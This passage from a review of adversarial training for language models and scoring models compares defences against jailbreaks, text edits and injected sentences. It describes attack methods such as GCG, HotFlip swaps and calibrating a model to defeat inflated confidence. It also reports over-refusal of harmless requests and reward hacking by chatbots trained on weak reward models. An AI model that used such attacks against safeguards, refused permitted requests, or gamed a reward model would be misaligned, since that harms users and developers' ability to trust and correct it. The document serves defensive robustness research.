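| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% (97.5%) | 19.8% (55%) | 12.1% (47.5%) |
| Llama3-8B, CAT | 6.3% (100%) | 0.0% (65%) | 4.5% (100%) |
| Llama3-8B, MixAT | 3.1% (90%) | 1.3% (100%) | – |

The clearest improvement is CAPO on Mistral-7B, where the attack success rate fell by more than half with almost no loss of compliance. Some other gains came with many more refusals. On Zephyr-7B, the most robust version of CAPO refused about half of the harmless requests. The improvement over MixAT is also small in absolute terms, with GCG succeeding on two of 40 requests instead of five.

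Too much reweighting can make training less effective. On Mistral-7B, the attack success rate was lowest at an $r$ of about 0.1 and rose at larger values. Fixing $\lambda$ at 5 gave a rate of 53.6%, worse than CAPO without reweighting. As with word swaps, a high loss may also just mean that an example is mislabelled.

Zhang and colleagues caution that WARDEN can only emphasise attacks the base method already generates. They didn't test it against PAIR or diffusion prompts, the kinds of attack that most often got past the methods it builds on.

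Recent theory may explain why training on meaningless vectors protects against real prompts. A 2025 paper by Fu, Ding and Wang found that training against adversarial suffixes of one length can protect against longer suffixes, whose length grows with the square of the training length. A 2026 paper by Fu and Wang uses the theory of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, to explain how robustness in embedding space carries over to jailbreaks made of real tokens.

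### The cost in refused harmless requests

In Hu and colleagues' tests, Llama3-8B complied with 66.0% of the harmless requests in XSTest before training and 46.4% after DAT, so it stopped answering about three in ten of those it used to answer. Compliance was also 46.4% after CAT and slightly lower after LAT and MixAT, so DAT's extra protection did not reduce compliance further on this model. On Qwen2.5-14B it did, as compliance fell from 74.8% to 54.4% with CAT and to 46.4% with DAT.

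Simple tests miss most of this over-refusal. A version of Zephyr-7B trained with CAT answered 97.5% of the 40 simple harmless requests but only 50.8% of XSTest. Zhang and colleagues used only the simple set, so WARDEN probably causes more over-refusal than they measured. Exam-style benchmarks miss even more, because evaluators usually run them without the formatting that marks the input as a conversation. R2D2 kept nearly all of Zephyr's MMLU score but complied with only 30% of the simple requests.

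Some of the refusals depend on phrasing. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered a polite version of the same request. The harmful requests in the training data are mostly blunt commands, and the model seems to have learned to refuse blunt commands. Polite wording also got it to answer harmful requests, so relying on phrasing made it less safe as well as less useful. Models trained with CAT showed some of the same behaviour, though they refused far fewer harmless requests.

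The perturbations may also be a cause. Embedding-space training assumes that the model should refuse every perturbed version of a harmful request, just as word-substitution training assumes that every altered text keeps its label. XSTest's requests resemble harmful ones, so some may fall in the region where the model has learned to refuse. This assumption is harder to check in embedding space, because a person can spot a wrong label by reading a text with swapped words but can't read a perturbed vector.

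The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In the MixAT experiments on Llama3-8B, XSTest compliance was 84.4% after training on rewordings alone but 48.4% after CAT, which suggests that the perturbations were responsible. But in Hu and colleagues' experiments, training on diffusion prompts without perturbations accounted for 12.4 of the 19.6 points lost. A more direct test would compare how close refused and answered XSTest requests are to the perturbed training points.

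Developers can choose how much usefulness to give up for robustness. Hu and colleagues varied the number of attack steps and the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. When DAT's compliance was close to the original model's, it resisted diffusion prompts about as well as the older methods did at their usual settings. MixAT can be adjusted after training because it stores what the model learned in a separate set of small matrices, which developers can scale up or down before adding them to the original weights. On Zephyr-7B, scaling the matrices to between half and full strength kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness, while going above full strength mainly increased refusals.

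## Whether the gains hold against other attacks and stronger tests

Adversarial training is most useful if it also protects a model against kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. This robustness to unseen attacks is different from transfer, in which a text altered to fool one model also fools another.

### An early warning from reading comprehension

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) attacked systems that answer a question by picking out words from a paragraph. Their attack, AddSent, appends to the paragraph a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the added sentence was "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

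"Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems" tested 16 published systems by adding a misleading sentence to the paragraph they were questioned on. The attack cut their average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 measures, from 0 to 100, how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. People were much harder to mislead, and their score fell by only 3.4 points when the paragraph had one such sentence, chosen at random.

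Jia and Liang then retrained one of the systems, BiDAF, on the original data plus a version of each training example with an added sentence. They tested it on AddSent and on a slight variant, AddSentMod, which puts the added sentence at the start of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" when the question asks for a person.

| Test paragraphs | F1, normal training | F1, training with added sentences |
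|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining raised BiDAF's score by 35.6 points against the original attack but by only 4.9 against the variant. The model seems to have learned mainly to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, found the same failure in a stronger system. After training on AddSent, the system scored 79.6 on AddSent, 52.0 when the added sentence was moved to the start, and 46.9 when the fake answers were changed too. Moving the sentence therefore caused most of the drop in score.

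More varied training examples largely fixed this. Wang and Bansal inserted each misleading sentence at a random position and drew its fake answer at random from the real answers of the same type in the training data. The system then scored between 76.0 and 77.5 on every version of the attack, and its score on unaltered paragraphs fell by only about a point. But every version inserts a single sentence modelled on the question, so the result is little evidence of how the system would handle typos or paraphrases.

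Adversarial training in embedding space, which uses no inserted sentences, has had mixed results against attacks that add sentences to a paragraph. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reports that it raised RoBERTa's F1 on two sets of such paragraphs by about 5%. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) found that this kind of training improved ordinary performance, but concluded that it isn't designed to defend against sentences written with human knowledge.

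### Five kinds of training for scoring models

Tamber and colleagues ran a much broader test in 2026, with several kinds of training and several kinds of attack. They trained a retriever based on BERT, a reranker based on Qwen3-0.6B and a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B, and attacked each of them in up to five ways:

- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
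- HotFlip swaps use the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens.
- Masked-model swaps take replacements from ModernBERT, much as BERT-ATTACK takes them from BERT.
- Sentence injection inserts an unrelated sentence.
- Query injection pastes the search query into an irrelevant passage. It doesn't apply to reward models.

The three editing attacks alter an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, or a rejected answer until it outscores the preferred one. Sentence injection inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeds if the text's score rises at all.

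The five training methods use simple edits, HotFlip swaps, inserted text, embedding-space perturbations and paraphrases. For edits, swaps and inserted sentences, Tamber and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the model's score, $x$ the original text, $x'$ the altered text and $w$ the strength of the training. An edit that raises the score from 1.2 to 1.7 adds a penalty of $0.25w$, while an edit that lowers the score adds nothing. This method assumes less than adversarial training of a classifier does, because the edit may change the text's meaning or lower its quality, as long as it doesn't make the text better.

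Paraphrase training instead reduces the difference between the scores of a text and its paraphrase. A sixth version combines all the methods except paraphrasing, which had helped little.

### Training strength and robustness

Tamber and colleagues trained each model with each method at three strengths and calculated the rank correlation between strength and robustness, counting the ordinary model as strength zero. A correlation of 1 would mean that robustness always rose with strength. In the table below, positive numbers mean that protection tended to improve with strength, so the signs for the two injection attacks are opposite to the paper's.

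| Model and attack | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Embeddings | Inserted text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, simple edits | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Retriever, HotFlip | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Retriever, masked-model swaps | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Retriever, sentence injection | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Retriever, query injection | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
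| Reranker, simple edits | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.68 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Reranker, HotFlip | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Reranker, masked-model swaps | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Reranker, sentence injection | −0.32 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Reranker, query injection | −0.03 | 0.12 | −0.20 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Reward model, simple edits | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Reward model, HotFlip | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
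| Reward model, masked-model swaps | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Reward model, sentence injection | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Training on simple edits or HotFlip swaps made every model more robust to all three editing attacks, including masked-model swaps, which none of the training methods used. Protection against inserted text was much less reliable. For the reranker, stronger training on simple edits made sentence injection more effective.

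Training on inserted text gave the best protection against inserted text on all three models. It also helped substantially against edits on the reward model, but not on the other two.

A high correlation doesn't mean the gain was large. The next table gives the success rates of attacks on the reward model after medium-strength training, with the average number of search steps in brackets.

| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Sentence injection |
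|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.3% (97.9) | 95.3% (93.8) | 99.3% (48.6) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71.4) | 1.79% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76.2) | 2.04% |
| Embeddings | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (65.8) | 1.99% |
| Inserted text | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (73.5) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61.3) | 2.23% |
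| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83.1) | 0.03% |

Combined training cut the success of simple edits by about a third, but swaps generated with a masked language model still nearly always worked. On the other two models, it helped most clearly against sentence injection, whose success rate fell from 31.2% to 10.4% on the retriever and from 21.1% to 0.3% on the reranker.

On the reward model, HotFlip training alone, at its highest strength, defended against edits better than the combination did, lowering the success rates of the three editing attacks to 30.3%, 42.0% and 89.7%. Sentence injection still succeeded 1.04% of the time, so the combined version offers broader protection at medium strength.

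More training data may also help, even without adversarial training. Tamber and colleagues tested three Skywork reward models trained on 26 million human or machine preferences between answers. Simple edits succeeded on 86.0% of attempts against the 1-billion-parameter model, 57.3% against the 3-billion one and 84.0% against the 8-billion one. The 3-billion model did about as well as the adversarially trained Llama model of the same size, but the largest model was less robust.

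### Why the number of steps matters

The editing attacks keep the 16 best versions of a text at each step and try 16 changes to each, for up to 512 steps. With so many attempts, almost every attack eventually succeeds, so the success rate no longer shows whether one model is somewhat stronger than another. HotFlip succeeded every time on the retriever both before and after combined training, but the average number of steps rose from 16.2 to 24.2, so the attack had become harder.

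These averages count every failed attack as 512 steps. For simple edits on the reward model, combined training raised the average from 98 to 276. Without the failures, the averages work out at

$$\frac{97.9 - 0.067 \times 512}{0.933} \approx 68 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{276 - 0.373 \times 512}{0.627} \approx 136$$

The successful attacks therefore took about twice as many steps, and the rest of the increase comes from attacks that failed. This second average covers only successful attacks, so it leaves out the cases where training helped most.

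A long attack is a valid test only if a bad answer is still bad after hundreds of edits. That is a safe assumption for typos, which mostly produce gibberish, but masked-model swaps add readable new content. In one example, 113 swaps turned part of a passage about trees into confused text about coffee, and the passage then ranked first for a question about caffeine. It didn't answer the question, so the ranking was wrong. With a reward model, though, a swap could correct a wrong number in a rejected answer, which would then deserve a higher score. Some of the 97% may therefore be legitimate score changes.

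### Ordinary performance and reward hacking

Combined training slightly improved ordinary performance on search tasks. The retriever's average score rose from 57.0 to 57.7 out of 100, and the reranker's from 61.5 to 62.4. The 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%, but an 8-billion-parameter one's rose from 66.9% to 67.8%.

Robust reward models are useful because developers train chatbots to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training is in effect an attack on the reward model with a very large number of attempts. If the reward model overrates some kinds of bad answer, the chatbot can learn to produce them, which researchers call reward hacking.

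Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an ordinary reward model and with adversarially trained ones. Gemini 3 Flash compared the resulting chatbots' answers to 1,774 prompts. The chatbot trained with the medium-strength combined reward model won 46.3% of the comparisons and lost 42.6%. When training penalised the chatbot more for departing from its original behaviour, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%.

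These differences are small but statistically significant. The chatbots trained with robust reward models also stayed closer to their original behaviour. This is consistent with less reward hacking, though neither measure counts hacked answers directly. Better accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole benefit, because a more strongly trained reward model had a slightly higher loss on ordinary data than the undefended one, yet produced chatbots about as good as those from the medium-strength version.

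### Small attack budgets

An attack that stops early can make a defence look much better than it is. Tamber and colleagues attacked two retrievers with simple edits, first with a search of 8 versions, 8 changes and 128 steps, and then with their usual larger search:

| Retriever | Success rate, small search | Success rate, large search |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Strong training on simple edits | 9.3% | 78.0% |

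The large search can score up to 16 times as many candidates as the small one. Training appears to prevent about 87% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed with the small search, but only 22% with the large one. The 22% figure is the better guide to chatbot training, where the search is long. The 87% figure may be realistic for someone who can submit only a few texts before a website blocks them. Papers should therefore report the search budget with any success rate.

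### Confidence that hides the search signal

Many attacks choose each change by how far it lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that a model can hide this signal without changing any of its decisions. A classifier turns the logit $l_c$ for each label into a probability:

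$$P(c) = \frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Suppose the logits for a review are 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", which gives "positive" a probability of 0.88. Swapping in a synonym lowers the first logit to 1.5 and the probability to 0.82, and TextFooler uses this drop to identify the swap as useful. If $T$ is 0.01, both probabilities round to 1, so the attack can't use them to identify useful swaps.

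Changing the temperature does not change which logit is larger, so every text that fooled the model before still fools it, but the attack is less likely to find one. Raina and colleagues compared TextFooler's rankings of the words in a review for a normal model and for the same model with inflated confidence. The average rank correlation was only 0.29.

The table gives the accuracy of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on short film reviews after each attack, with and without calibration. Calibration rescales the model's confidence to a sensible range before the attack begins.

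| Model | TextFooler | TextFooler, calibrated | PWWS | PWWS, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 17.8% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| Same model, inflated confidence | 54.4% | 17.8% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| DDi adversarial training | 56.5% | 18.4% | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| PGD training, normalised gradients | 58.0% | 17.7% | 64.5% | 25.2% |
| PGD training, ordinary gradients | 19.9% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 26.7% |

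DDi and PGD are both embedding-space methods. DDi rescales the gradient to a fixed length at every weight update, and this step made models almost 100% confident in all their predictions. Adding the same step to PGD had the same effect. A developer can therefore create false robustness by accident through what looks like a technical detail of training.

To calibrate the model, an attacker needs its logits and some labelled texts. The attacker finds the temperature at which the model's probabilities best fit the correct labels, runs the attack on the rescaled outputs, and submits the resulting texts to the original model.

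Calibration barely changed the results of the training methods that didn't normalise gradients, so their smaller gains appear to be real. One of these methods adds examples from DeepWordBug, a character-editing attack, to the training data. It raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 20.1% to 37.4%, but accuracy under three unseen word-substitution attacks rose by only 3 to 6 points.

### Reused examples and fresh attacks

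The A2T experiments showed that a retrained model can classify most of the old model's adversarial examples correctly and still be easy to attack directly. One reason is that an attack like TextFooler stops as soon as the old model's prediction changes, so the altered text may have only just crossed that model's decision boundary. Retraining moves the boundary slightly and can put many of these texts back on the correct side, even if others nearby would now fool the model. Some of the improvement would appear after any retraining, since adversarial examples often fail to transfer even between similar models.

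The DDi model shows how large the error can be. These are the published percentages, expressed as the number of correct answers per 1,000 film reviews:

| Test with TextFooler | Correct answers per 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|
| Old model, fresh attack | 178 |
| DDi model, examples made against the old model | 525 |
| DDi model, fresh attack without calibration | 565 |
| DDi model, fresh attack with calibration | 184 |

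Under a fresh, calibrated attack, the model classifies only 6 more reviews correctly after DDi training, although results on the reused examples suggested that the number had nearly tripled. The test on reused examples therefore missed about 340 reviews on which the new model was still vulnerable.

Rerunning the attack isn't enough by itself, because the uncalibrated attack did even worse than the old examples. An attack designed for a model should normally do at least as well against it as examples borrowed from another model, so if it does worse, something is probably disrupting the search.

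The better test is an adaptive attack, which researchers design to get around a particular defence and run against the defended model. Adaptive attacks have shown that several image defences were less robust than they appeared. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, found that layered defences for language models make attacks less successful but do not stop them all.

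### The 2025 benchmark

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, compared eight defences that need no list of synonyms, using six datasets covering film reviews, paraphrases, inference and commonsense questions. On the four classification datasets, they attacked BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and the more recent embedding model BGE-M3 with TextFooler and with TextBugger, which mixes character and word changes. They kept TextAttack's default settings and attacked each full test set, whereas earlier studies often used a small sample. They also measured clean accuracy, the number of queries and the resources needed for training.

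The defences fall into two groups. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT perturb embeddings during training. The others change how strongly training pushes the model towards full confidence:

- Flooding-X keeps the training loss from falling below a set level.
- Label smoothing trains the model to leave a little probability for the wrong labels. Wang and Lin tested a standard and an adversarial version.
- TTSO divides the logits by a temperature of 10 during training.
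- TTSO++, Wang and Lin's own method, raises that temperature slightly when the model is uncertain.

The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy after TextFooler on three of the datasets, and the training time on SST-2 as a multiple of normal training.

| Defence | SST-2 (film reviews) | MRPC (paraphrases) | SciTail (inference) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 6.1% | 42.8% | 1 |
| PGD | 8.8% | 5.3% | 43.3% | 6.3 |
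| FreeLB | 6.4% | 6.4% | 44.2% | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | 9.2% | 10.0% | 46.4% | 4.2 |
| Flooding-X | 5.4% | 4.8% | 43.3% | 1.2 |
| Label smoothing | 11.6% | 9.2% | 45.6% | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 23.5% | 10.6% | 44.2% | 1.2 |
| TTSO | 45.6% | 46.4% | 51.3% | 1.1 |
| TTSO++ | 48.9% | 50.4% | 53.2% | 1.1 |

TTSO++ usually came first and TTSO second, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. Label smoothing generally came third on film reviews, but the order of the other defences varied between datasets and models. The embedding-space methods usually did little better than no defence, despite taking much longer to train. The differences were smaller on commonsense questions. On one set of these, TTSO++ raised RoBERTa's after-attack accuracy from 58.0% to 63.0%.

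TTSO++'s design seems unlikely to explain its lead of several points over TTSO. It sets the temperature to $10 + 0.5H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction. With two labels, $H$ can't exceed 0.69, so the temperature only varies between 10 and 10.35. Some of the lead may come from chance variation between training runs.

The bigger doubt is about all the temperature methods. Raina and colleagues, who introduced TTSO, found that high-temperature training gives some real robustness because the model learns logits that are further apart. But if developers then use the model at a temperature of 1, these wider gaps also make it extremely confident. For DeBERTa trained at a temperature of 200, correcting this overconfidence through calibration reduced accuracy under TextFooler from 56.6% to 26.8%.

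Wang and Lin credit TTSO's lead to better calibration, but their protocol doesn't include calibrating the models before the attack. Both papers trained models at a temperature of 10 on the same short film reviews and attacked them with TextFooler, so their results allow a rough comparison:

| Model | Wang and Lin: normal → TTSO | Raina and colleagues, calibrated: normal → TTSO |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.9% → 35.3% | 21.0% → 25.9% |
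| RoBERTa | 6.8% → 42.4% | 17.0% → 22.0% |
| DeBERTa | 9.9% → 47.8% | 18.8% → 23.2% |

The gain is 31 to 38 points in the benchmark and 4 to 5 points with calibration. The normally trained models also differ between the papers, so calibration isn't the only difference. Still, much of the winning margin may come from disrupting the attack's search, and repeating the benchmark with calibrated attacks would show how much. Label smoothing should be checked the same way, since it also changes the confidence scores that guide the attack.
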